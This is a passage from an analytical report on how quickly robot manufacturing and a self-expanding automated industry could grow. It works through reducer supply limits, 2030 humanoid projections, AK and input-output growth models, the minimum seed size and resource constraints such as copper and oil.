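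The current supply of reducers therefore limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is 30 times the output of 2025, but only about eight times the rate of shipments in the third quarter of 2026. The practical limit is lower because industrial arms and other machines use the same reducers. Torque sensors and the encoders that measure joint position would run short next, at 1.25 million humanoids a year.

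The limit also depends on the robot's design. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers demand for robot parts nearly impossible to estimate, partly because there is no standard parts list. Hands make the largest difference. Optimus has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand. If each of these needed a strain wave gear, world output would supply only about 107,000 such robots a year.

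Denain and Rivière doubt that this will hold robots back soon, since warehouse work and simple manufacturing don't require such dexterous hands. Better software has also let robots do precise work with simple grippers. But in an industry that repairs its own machines, robots would have to handle small screws, cables and connectors, so they might need better hands than warehouse robots do.

Reducers are at least much easier to make than chips. Their parts must be accurate to within micrometres rather than nanometres, and the factories don't need clean rooms. A seed with good gear-cutting and grinding machines could plausibly make its own reducers. Denain and Rivière expect existing suppliers to double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030 even without a surge in demand. If demand does surge, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

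Musk's plan for 20,000 robots a week amounts to about a million a year. If each robot used the parts on Denain and Rivière's list, they would need twice the world's present output of planetary and cycloidal reducers, so even the expected doubling of that output would barely cover them. Tesla could use fewer reducers with a different design.

### Projections for 2030

Denain and Rivière imagine that demand surges at the end of 2027, when factories are making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months, or growing it 2.5-fold a year. They multiply this yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2, so output grows 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold a year. After three years, factories would be making about 9 to 34 million humanoids a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

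Their estimates from factories and parts are lower. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, which would leave only about two years of rapid growth. The table shows the yearly rates they think possible at the end of 2030.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
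| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

To reach 1.5 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, production would have to double slightly more than once a year from its rate in the third quarter of 2026. To reach 10 million, it would have to double about every seven months, slightly faster than it has recently. Reaching the middle of the range therefore wouldn't take unprecedented growth, but there would have to be customers for millions of robots.

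Market analysts, who don't assume a surge, expect far fewer. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030, and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports a forecast of 500,000. Both forecasts are close to the current reducer limit.

A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype and 100 million or more robots. Starting from 50,000 robots a year, output would have to double every one to two years. Denain and Rivière project a doubling time of 10 to 16 months for mature robots, which overlaps with the faster half of that range.

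Epoch AI also published a series of ten forecasting questions on robotics with the website Metaculus. *Questions by exmateriae* lists the estimates as of early December 2026. Forecasters give an 80% chance that a company or state will launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031. The 20 very large factories needed to make 10 million humanoids a year would cost about $150 billion if each cost the $7.59 billion that Hyundai is spending on its car factory in Georgia. Forecasters also expect Chinese companies to supply 67% of precision reducers by the end of 2030. Only 31 people answered the question about the $500 billion project and 11 the one about reducers, so neither forecast carries much weight.

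### Growth without new workers or outside suppliers

In all these cases, a single industry grew by taking workers and materials from the rest of the economy. Employment in American aircraft factories rose from under 100,000 in 1939 to about 2 million in 1943. The American economy took more than five years to double after 1939, while wartime output of fighter planes doubled every eight months.

Robot makers could draw on the rest of the economy in the same way for a long time. Ten million humanoids a year at $20,000 each would cost $200 billion, less than 1% of what the world invests annually in buildings and equipment. Robot production could therefore double many times before it strained the whole economy. A self-expanding industry is harder to grow, because its mines, power stations and chemical plants must expand as fast as its robot factories.

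The demand-shock range of 10 to 16 months is close to Forethought's estimate that fully automated robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. This doesn't independently support the estimate, because wartime factories made tanks and aircraft, not copies of themselves and all their suppliers. These cases also don't set an upper limit on speed. Denain and Rivière expect capable robots to speed up construction and parts production after the first few waves.

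Robots may not be able to help build factories for several years. In June 2026, the 19 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* expected robots to be able to build one unaided in August 2030. The December forecast for robots that can build a small house on their own is August 2032. Building a factory is a larger and more complicated job than either, so if these forecasts are right, people would still build most of the first wave of robot factories.

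## What growth models say about a minimum start

In the simplest growth model where machines can build factories without people, a seed of any size will grow. There is a minimum size only if some costs or plants don't shrink along with the seed.

### The AK model

If machines do all the work, an economy's yearly output Y depends only on its stock of productive equipment K:

Y = A × K

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that they revised in 2025, describe A as "how many machines a machine can build per year". It is the inverse of the capital-output ratio. If the owners reinvest a share s of output, and a fraction d of the equipment wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate

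g = sA − d

For example, suppose that each year equipment produces output equal to its own value (A = 1), the owners reinvest 80% of that output, and 10% of the equipment wears out. Then g is 0.7, and the stock doubles in about a year.

The formula doesn't include the size of the seed, so a smaller seed grows at the same percentage rate but takes longer to reach a given size. The seed grows only if sA is greater than d. If equipment makes a twentieth of its own value in a year while a tenth of it wears out, a seed of any size will shrink.

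Growth accelerates if A rises. In Trammell and Korinek's example, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. Forethought estimates how fast growth might accelerate from records of costs falling as production expands. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of production, which would double the growth rate. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, a millionfold expansion takes about six years instead of 20. But costs fall as the whole world's production grows, and a small seed adds almost nothing to that, so its first doublings would bring much smaller savings.

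### Where a minimum comes from

The AK model assumes that half a factory makes half as much. This fails if the industry has a yearly cost F that stays the same at any size, such as a core team of engineers, a control centre or a minimum order of imported parts. If the industry pays this cost out of its own output, then

dK/dt = gK − F

The seed grows only if it is larger than F/g. As an illustration, take a fixed cost of $1 billion a year and a growth rate of 0.5. The minimum seed is then $2 billion, and small differences around that figure matter a great deal:

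| Seed | Result |
|---|---|
| $1.8 billion | Nothing left after 4.6 years |
| $2 billion | No growth |
| $2.2 billion | $20 billion after 9 years |
| $4 billion | $20 billion after 4.4 years |
| $4 billion, with no fixed cost | $20 billion after 3.2 years |

Costs that rise with the size of the industry slow its growth at every size. If every dollar of equipment needs ten cents' worth of imported parts a year, g falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the minimum seed rises to $2.5 billion. Without a fixed cost, there would still be no minimum.

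Investors could start with less than F/g and pay the fixed cost themselves until the industry can cover it. In the original example, a seed of $0.5 billion would take 2.8 years to reach $2 billion, and the investors would pay $2.8 billion in the meantime. They would spend $3.3 billion in total, so starting with $2 billion would be cheaper. A small start makes more sense when nobody knows whether the machines will work, because the investors can stop early.

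The same reasoning applies to the seed estimated earlier to cost $110 million to $850 million, which makes $150 million worth of machinery a year. If a tenth of its equipment wears out and is replaced each year, the cheapest version has $139 million a year left for fixed costs and growth, and the most expensive has $65 million. A permanent team of 300 engineers at $200,000 each would cost $60 million a year. That would leave $79 million for growth in the cheapest version but only $5 million in the most expensive, which would barely grow.

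Economies of scale also create a minimum. Under the 0.6 rule, a plant that costs half as much makes less than half as much, so A falls as the seed shrinks. If a $10 billion industry had an sA of 0.8 and a d of 0.1, and every plant followed the rule, sA would fall to d at about 4% of that size, or $440 million. Below that size, the industry would wear out faster than it could replace itself. It could avoid this limit by buying the products that need the largest plants.

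### What the published models assume

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) gave one of the first estimates of economic growth with machines that can replace workers. Its model starts with an ordinary economy that grows by 4.3% a year. Once computers become cheap enough, they take over human jobs and growth rises to 45% a year, a doubling time of 18 months. If jobs that only people can do keep a 5% share of the economy, the doubling time is 27 months.

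Hanson assumes that equipment never wears out and starts work immediately, which makes growth faster. He also assumes that doubling all inputs less than doubles output, which makes it slower. His result depends mostly on the assumption that the price of computers halves every two years. If computers stopped getting cheaper, his formula would give growth of about 4.3% a year, no faster than before, so reinvestment alone doesn't produce rapid growth in his model.

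In the AK model, the basic case in Trammell and Korinek's work, the stock of equipment grows at sA − d, where s is the share of output reinvested, A is output per unit of equipment and d is the depreciation rate. "Economic Growth under Transformative AI" also shows that if machines can make more machines without human labour, equipment grows at this rate even if restaurants and hospitals still need people. The starting industry therefore has to automate mines, power stations and factories, but not consumer services.

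Natural resources change the result. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of the economy below 5%. If this share stays fixed at 5% and machines replace all labour, long-run output grows 20 times as fast as technology improves, compared with 1.5 times if capital's share is a third, as it is now. Technical progress of 1% a year would then give 20% annual growth instead of 1.5%. But if technology stopped improving, growth would eventually stop too.

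Trammell and Korinek also calculate when it becomes worth building robots. If equipment accounts for a third of production and labour for the rest, a robot that can fully replace a worker is worth building once it costs less than twice the capital per worker. The United States has about $390,000 of capital per worker, including buildings, so such a robot would be worth building if it cost less than about $780,000. Existing humanoids cost much less than that, but they can't replace a worker.

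Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask how cheap an artificial worker must be for the economy to grow by 30% a year with no technical progress. Their answer is

cost per worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Estimates of the human brain's computing power give a cost of $15,000, which would require the economy to reinvest 20% of its output. This is the cost of a year's computing, not the price of the chips, but the same figures imply a similar chip price of about $19,000. If 30% of all equipment wore out each year, the economy would have to reinvest 40% of its output.

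They leave out the cost of robots, which matters a great deal for physical work. Their model reduces to an AK model, because the economy can buy both workers and equipment with its output. If every artificial worker also needed a robot, the results before wear would be:

| Cost of one artificial worker | A | Reinvestment needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 (computing only) | 1.5 | 20% |
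| $35,000 (with a $20,000 robot) | 0.84 | 36% |
| $115,000 (with a $100,000 robot) | 0.36 | 82% |

Some of the workers would do office work and need no robot, so the right figure for a whole economy is in between. Either way, the price of robots affects growth more than the price of computing does.

*Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021) gives an exact condition for robots to be able to replace themselves. If ordinary machinery were almost free, so that work was the only cost of making robots, one unit of robot work would have to produce more than one new unit of robot work. This condition always holds when machinery can easily substitute for work; otherwise, it holds only if the robots are productive enough.

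In Ray and Mookherjee's example, a unit of robot work does ν times as much as a unit of human work, and the robots meet the model's condition for sustained growth if ν is above 0.5. Ray and Mookherjee prove that income per person then grows without limit, even with no technical progress, if some households are patient enough to keep saving.

Robots that only just pass would still be useless for starting an industry. In the same example, new machines depend equally on machinery and work, and A comes to

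A = (√(2ν) − 1) / 2

At ν = 0.6, equipment makes only about 5% of its own value in each period, so the industry shrinks if 10% of its equipment wears out per period. At that rate of wear, ν has to be at least 0.72 for the industry to maintain its size. At ν = 1, equipment makes 21% of its own value in each period. As in the AK model, whether the industry grows depends on productivity, not on the number of robots at the start.

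| Model | Growth rate | Is reinvestment enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 45% a year | No, computers must keep getting cheaper |
| Trammell and Korinek, without scarce resources | sA − d | Yes |
| Trammell and Korinek, with a 5% resource share | 20 times the rate of technical progress | Not in the long run |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, with fixed technology | 30% a year or more if artificial workers are cheap enough | Yes |
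| Ray and Mookherjee | No estimate | Yes, if robots are productive enough and people save |

None of these models has a minimum seed, because none includes a fixed cost or a minimum plant size. They were built to describe whole economies, where both are too small to matter.

National statistics don't yet show machines making machines without labour. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows each dollar spent on a product down its supply chain and measures the share that ends up paying for capital instead of labour. A share of 100% would mean machines make the product and everything that goes into it. In July 2026, the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly. These statistics would probably miss a single small seed, but they show that the surrounding economy still depends on workers.

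### Two quick estimates of the doubling time

Forethought estimates A from two sets of prices, assuming today's machines and plenty of AI to control them. The first estimate compares the value of the equipment in American factories with the value those factories add each year. The published figures are $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion, but both should be in trillions. The formulas for both estimates are also printed upside down and should divide the cost of the equipment by its yearly output.

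Done correctly, the first calculation gives a replication time of 5.4/2.6, or 2.1 years, which is how long factories take to produce their own value. The doubling time is shorter, at 0.69 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years. It rises to 1.8 years if a tenth of the equipment wears out each year. Forethought gives a doubling time of about two years because it treats the replication time as the doubling time.

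Forethought then adjusts for several factors. Building factories takes time, and replacing human labour costs money, but automated factories can run day and night, and good AI management might make them two to four times as productive. It concludes that the doubling time would be about a year or less.

Replacing labour could cost more than this suggests. American factories employ about 13 million people. One $100,000 robot for each of them would add $1.3 trillion of equipment and raise the doubling time, before allowing for wear, from 1.4 to 1.8 years. Robots that worked all three shifts would reduce this cost. Factories also depend on power stations and mines, which need more capital than factories do for each dollar of value they add.

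The second estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought points out that this is too fast, because a robot's price includes only a small part of the factory's cost. If a factory normally lasts ten years, the price of each year's robots covers a tenth of that cost. If the number of robots has to double in a year, the price of that year's robots must cover a whole new factory. For instance, if the factory accounts for a fifth of a robot's price, the payback time rises from five months to 13. Forethought therefore raises its estimate to one or two years, then halves it because AI would replace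 the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

This is the weaker of the two methods, and Forethought gives it less weight. The $240,000 is what a robot could earn while human labour is still scarce. Once there were hundreds of millions of robots, their work would sell for much less. The estimate therefore applies to the early years, when a robot maker can sell labour to the rest of the economy and buy parts from it.

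Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that his estimate of about a year agrees with Hanson, Trammell and Korinek, and Forethought. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hanson's result comes from falling computer prices, Trammell and Korinek don't estimate A, and Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest the factory method.

### Diminishing returns

In the AK model, doubling the equipment (K) exactly doubles output. Critics call this a knife-edge because growth eventually stops if output rises with K to the power of 0.99 instead of 1, and accelerates without limit if the power is above 1. Open Philanthropy found in a 2021 report that most theories of steady growth depend on a coincidence of this kind. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that forecasts of explosive growth simply follow from assuming one.

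The objection is right about the very long run, but an industry that expands a millionfold doesn't need growth to last forever. The table starts with the earlier example, in which sA is 0.8 and d is 0.1, and shows what happens at lower powers:

| Power of K | Output per unit of equipment after a thousandfold expansion | Expansion at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Never |
| 0.95 | 71% | 10¹⁸-fold |
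| 0.9 | 50% | A billionfold |
| 0.8 | 25% | 33,000-fold |
| 0.7 | 13% | A thousandfold |

A power of 0.95, which corresponds to a 5% share for natural resources, would hardly matter, but a power of 0.7 would stop the industry at a thousand times its original size. Diminishing returns also don't create a minimum seed, because they make equipment most productive when there is little of it. A small seed would therefore grow fastest at the start.

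The Foundation for American Innovation cites Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of migrants means that each additional worker adds very little value. This happens when the number of workers rises much faster than the amount of equipment. A self-expanding industry would make both robots and equipment, so its robots would not run short of tools.

Research also has diminishing returns. The Foundation for American Innovation cites a finding that the productivity of American research halves every 13 years. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that AI could do far more research, and calculate that growth would accelerate if the exponent on K were above 0.68. The calculation uses an estimate from human research, which may not hold when research expands enormously. Their result for artificial workers avoids this problem because it needs no new technology.

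### Tasks that resist automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a chain of tasks that can only partly replace one another. However much some tasks produce, the others, called "weak links", still limit total output. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the productivity growth in American business since 1950 would not have happened if companies had automated no more tasks after that year. The figure is uncertain because they asked ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated.

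They then project two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks. In an earlier draft, they also considered a case in which machines never learn a few tasks. Growth in that case eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks.

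Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar model but get much larger gains from partial automation. If people still have to do 10% of tasks, output in their model could rise 100-fold. The simple limit for a fixed workforce is only tenfold, because it assumes that plentiful goods can't replace scarce ones at all. If replacement is harder and people still have to do a quarter of tasks, the gain in their model is only eightfold.

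These results are consistent with the AK model, which describes an economy after the last task has been automated. Jones and Tonetti estimate how long it might take to reach that point, and in their slow case they assume that AI will spread no faster than earlier machines did. A seed could start before then if it could hire people for the remaining tasks.

### Demand, land and regulation

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that production is pointless without consumers, and that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, they would end up with industry nobody uses, like China's empty cities. A seed that uses most of its output to copy itself needs few customers at first, but it must sell enough to pay for imports and fixed costs. Its investors must also expect somebody to want the final products.

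People may also prefer to get some services, such as teaching or therapy, from other people. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that if such preferences cover 5 to 10% of today's tasks, output could still grow by a factor of thousands. They add that gross domestic product could rise slowly while physical production of goods such as chips or weapons grew quickly.

Land limits how large an industry can become, but not whether it can start. Erdil and Besiroglu report that people have built on only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If land use grew in step with the economy, this would leave room for a 67-fold expansion, which would take 16 years at 30% annual growth, or six years if the economy doubled every year. A seed would be so small compared with today's economy that it could double many times before it noticeably added to land use.

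Regulation could affect the start much more. Erdil and Besiroglu think governments are unlikely (10 to 33%) to block explosive growth, because the gains would be so large. They point out that England tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its machines and skilled workers from going abroad, and failed. They also argue that AI will become cheaper to train and therefore harder to control. That argument doesn't apply to factories, which need land, permits and power lines and are easy to find.

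Even a temporary delay could be serious for a seed with high fixed costs. In the example with fixed costs of $1 billion a year, waiting two years for a permit with the staff already hired would cost $2 billion, as much as the seed.

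## Maximum growth calculated from input-output tables

In a one-sector growth model, the modeller has to supply the yearly output per unit of equipment. Binder, who trained as a physicist and works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, instead calculates the growth rate from official records of what American industries buy and own. He assumes full automation but no other new technology.

His method combines two older ideas, input-output tables and a way to find the fastest growth an economy can sustain if it reinvests all its surplus. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate.

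### The equation

Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. Three tables describe what the industries need per unit of that output:

- A gives the inputs an industry uses up, such as the steel in a car.
- B gives the equipment and buildings it must hold, such as the presses in a car factory.
- D gives the equipment and buildings it must replace each year.

If nobody consumes or exports anything, all output goes to these three uses:

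x = Ax + Dx + B × (dx/dt)

If every industry grows at the same rate g, then dx/dt = gx, and the equation becomes

(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is what remains of each product after industries have used up their inputs and replaced worn-out equipment. The right side is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. Solving the equation gives the maximum self-reproduction rate g and the mix of industries x that can sustain it.

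A case with two industries, materials and machines, shows how this works. Suppose they have these requirements per unit of yearly output:

| | Materials industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used up (A) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Machines used up, such as cutting tools (A) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Machines held (B) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Machines replaced each year, at 8% of those held (D) | 0.12 | 0.048 |

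No industry holds materials as equipment, so the two industries must use up all the materials they make. This means that x1 = 0.3x1 + 0.4x2, or x2 = 1.75x1. If materials output is 1, machine output is 1.75. The industries use up 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.45 of those machines. They hold 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.75 = 2.55 machines and replace 8% of them, or 0.20. That leaves 1.10 new machines to add to a stock of 2.55, so

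g = 1.10 / 2.55 = 0.43

and the economy doubles in 1.6 years.

Growth depends on the mix of output between the two industries. If both had an output of 1, the materials industry would produce more than the machine industry could use, and growth would fall to 0.25 per year, a doubling time of 2.7 years. Real economies start with the wrong mix, and Binder expects them to need several years to change it.

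### Data for 398 industries

The latest detailed American tables cover 2017. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates each entry of A by dividing the value of a product that an industry uses up by the value of the industry's output. For B, Binder starts with the value of the equipment and buildings used to produce each dollar of output, divides it among about 60 kinds of asset, such as trucks and metalworking machines, and matches each kind to the industry that makes it. D comes from official depreciation rates, which are typically 10 to 20% a year for equipment and 2 to 4% for buildings.

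The private equipment and buildings are worth about $27 trillion. Binder adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants, because private industry could not run without them.

The calculation covers 398 industries, but official figures for equipment cover only about 70 broader groups. The calculation therefore assigns every industry in a group the same amount of equipment per dollar of output.

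With free labour and present operating hours, the maximum growth rate is 0.61 a year, a doubling time of 1.1 years. The American economy grows far more slowly because, as Binder explains, people consume about four fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Investing much more would achieve little today, since the extra factories would have no workers.

### The cost of robots and computing

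Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and, by working almost around the clock, replaces four people who each cost $70,000 a year. Replacing each dollar of yearly manual labour therefore takes about ten cents' worth of robots.

Replacing all these workers, including those in offices, also requires computing. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and Binder assumes that it replaces 130 workers. That is about five cents of data-centre investment per dollar of yearly labour. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

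In the equation, industries own their robots, so robots go into B. They buy computing as a service, which goes into A, while the data centres hold the servers. The table gives the resulting growth rates per year:

| Operating hours | Free labour | With robots and computing | With both ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present operation | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
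| Emergency hours: day and night, with normal stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

Binder expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between the last two rows. These figures assume that machines wear out at the same yearly rate however many hours they run. If wear rose in proportion to use, the growth rate would fall by about 0.025 at emergency hours and 0.09 with no stops.

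In Binder's own figures, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips cuts growth at emergency hours by about 40%, raising the doubling time from 11 months to 18, though he later wrote that such an increase would not significantly affect growth. The doubling time rises roughly linearly with these costs, so if both were a hundred times as high as he assumes, it would be around eight years.

Computing could plausibly cost that much at first. Commenting on a forum as djbinder, Binder accepts that a thousandfold increase could greatly slow growth, but he expects prices to fall quickly.

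The fastest-growing economy has a very different mix of industries from today's:

| Industry | Present share of output | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

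Binder warns against taking the exact shares of output literally, because prices would change as the economy changed. Even so, robots make up less than 2% of output, while construction and machinery make up more than a third.

### Results for other countries

American industry might be unusually good at reproducing itself, so Binder repeated the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He assumed free labour and current operating hours, and used tables with 45 industries. Germany has the lowest rate, at 0.39, and France the highest reliable one, at 0.68. He set aside higher results for Britain and Ireland because of problems with the data. In Ireland, for instance, multinational companies record profits from production elsewhere.

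The other 16 countries have an average maximum growth rate of 0.54 per year, a doubling time of 1.3 years. The United States also has a rate of 0.54 when calculated from broad industry categories, compared with 0.61 from the detailed tables. Broad categories lower the calculated maximum because they combine industries that need a lot of equipment with industries that need little. The result doesn't depend on one country's accounts, but the sample excludes China, so it provides little evidence about growth there.

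The economics blogger Vienneau had already calculated maximum growth with zero wages for many more countries, including China, from 2001 tables. He gets 107% a year for the United States and 54% for China. The American figure equals a continuous rate of 0.73, close to Binder's, but this is partly a coincidence because Vienneau counts only the inputs that industries use up and leaves out the machines they must hold. In the two-industry example, his method would give 0.78 instead of 0.43.

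### Construction lags

The basic equation assumes that new equipment starts work at once. With a delay of τ years, it comes from the output of τ years ago, when the industry was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ). If the industry would grow at rate a without the delay, then

g = a × e^(−gτ)

The earlier calculation of factory construction times corresponds to a = 1. With a = 0.8 and a delay of half a year, g is 0.59, because 0.8 × e^(−0.3) is about 0.59. The doubling time rises from about 10 months to 14.

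Delays also reduce the benefit of better equipment. Doubling a from 0.8 to 1.6 raises growth from 0.59 to 0.98 with a half-year delay, but only from 0.38 to 0.54 with a two-year delay.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies separate delays to buildings and equipment, which each make up about half of the capital. At emergency hours, with robots and computing included, the growth rates are:

| Delay for equipment | No delay for buildings | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
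|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Binder uses an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Because builders spend the money gradually, a six-month average delay corresponds to a building that takes a year to finish. He thinks robots working day and night could finish most structures in three to six months.

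### Poorer ores

A growing economy uses its best deposits first. If the share of metal in the ore halves, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock per tonne of metal, so Binder assumes it needs twice as much equipment. Smelting costs don't change, because mines concentrate the ore to a standard quality first.

Copper production is harder to expand than that of any other metal industry uses in bulk. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now.

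| Size of the economy | Copper in the poorest ore mined | Equipment per tonne of copper | Equipment per tonne of iron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Twice | 0.37% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Five times | 0.25% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Ten times | 0.15% | 3.3 | 1.4 |

For metals as a whole, Binder finds that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings. Mining is a small industry, and most of the metal a fast-growing economy uses is steel, for which there is plenty of ore.

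Copper could still run short after about three doublings. People have mined around 800 million tonnes of it, and nearly all of that is still in use. With the same copper per unit of capital, an economy ten times as large would need another 7,200 million tonnes. Estimates of the remaining copper that mines might eventually extract, including undiscovered deposits, are only 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes. At concentrations below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms its own minerals, and extracting it takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

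Manufacturers would therefore have to replace much of the copper with aluminium. An aluminium wire needs 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Motors would be about 1.3 times as large, which is acceptable for most industrial machines. A small seed wouldn't have to make this substitution for many years, because it would use a negligible amount of metal at first.

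### Oil and electricity

Oil would run short sooner than metals. Drillers have extracted about half of the world's recoverable oil, and roughly 1,500 billion barrels remain. Binder estimates that building a second economy of the present size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. An economy five times the present size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than remains. Natural gas could support perhaps an eightfold to tenfold expansion and coal a much larger one, but burning that much would do enormous damage to the climate.

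An economy that switched entirely to electricity would need more equipment per unit of energy. The table gives growth rates at emergency hours, before construction lags, using costs projected for 2030:

| Energy supply | Growth rate | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Present mix | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Present mix, with oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Solar without batteries | 0.68 | 1.0 |
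| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 |

Four hours of storage isn't enough to run a factory through the night. Adding those batteries lengthens the doubling time by half a year, so twelve hours of storage would bring it to about 2.6 years if the effect rose in proportion. Some plants could need fewer batteries by working only in daylight, but their equipment would then be idle for most of each 24 hours.

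Binder's headline range allows for depletion and a cleaner grid by doubling the equipment needed by mines and by oil and gas fields. At emergency hours, this lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70 per year, a much smaller reduction than in his electrified cases. Applying the same construction lags to the nuclear or solar rate gives growth of 0.40 to 0.44 per year, or a doubling time of about 1.6 to 1.7 years. Binder writes that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

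### Reinvestment and consumption

The summary table in *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds these costs one at a time. In the last row, people also consume part of the output.

| Costs included | Present operation | Full capacity | Emergency hours | Every hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Doubled mining and fuel costs | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
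| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Before consumption, the maximum growth rate is 0.59 per year at emergency hours, which doubles the industry in 14 months, and 0.95 per year in nonstop operation, which doubles it in 9 months. With consumption, the doubling time is 1.2 to 2.2 years.

The last row comes from a standard economic model, named after Frank Ramsey, in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later. In the long run, the economy grows at

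(g − ρ) / θ

Here ρ is the yearly rate at which the planner discounts future well-being, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Most estimates of θ are between 1 and 2. The row fits ρ of about 0.1 and θ of about 1.5. With a maximum growth rate of 0.95, for example, these values give a growth rate of (0.95 − 0.1)/1.5 = 0.57, so the economy reinvests about 60% of its surplus.

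Nobody knows whether people would save this much. Binder argues that competition would push reinvestment up. If two countries start at the same size with a maximum growth rate of 0.8, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

Binder also gives a simpler example, in which an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. That implies a maximum growth rate of about 0.83 per year, which makes little allowance for construction lags or resource costs. If the maximum rate were 0.59 instead, an economy reinvesting half its output would double about every 28 months.

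### Leaner methods

All these rates are for industries that keep their present methods and merely replace people with machines. In the third part of his series, Binder models four changes to other existing or past methods that would suit cheap robot labour and fast growth.

Companies could do without everything that exists only for their human workers, such as offices, payroll services and driver's cabs. With more detailed construction lags, this raises growth at emergency hours from 0.68 to 0.88. Binder is most confident in this change.

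AI could also run every plant about as well as the best ones. Binder puts the gap between a top plant and an average one at about 50% and assumes that AI could close a third of it, since the rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement errors.

Equipment could be cheaper and less durable. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine is a negligible part of the stock for nearly all of that time. A machine that costs less and lasts five years may be a better investment. It is very uncertain how much cost and durability can be reduced. Binder took his limits for each kind of equipment from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which had no measurements to base them on.

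Finally, factories could use more labour and less equipment. Robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage, so much labour-saving machinery would no longer be worth its cost. With all four changes, the maximum growth rate is 1.28 to 1.41 a year.

### Why 1947 methods grow faster

If labour were free, only equipment would limit growth, and the American economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as today's. Since 1947, companies have raised output per worker mostly by giving each worker more machinery. This saves labour but increases the equipment needed for each tonne of steel or kilowatt-hour of electricity.

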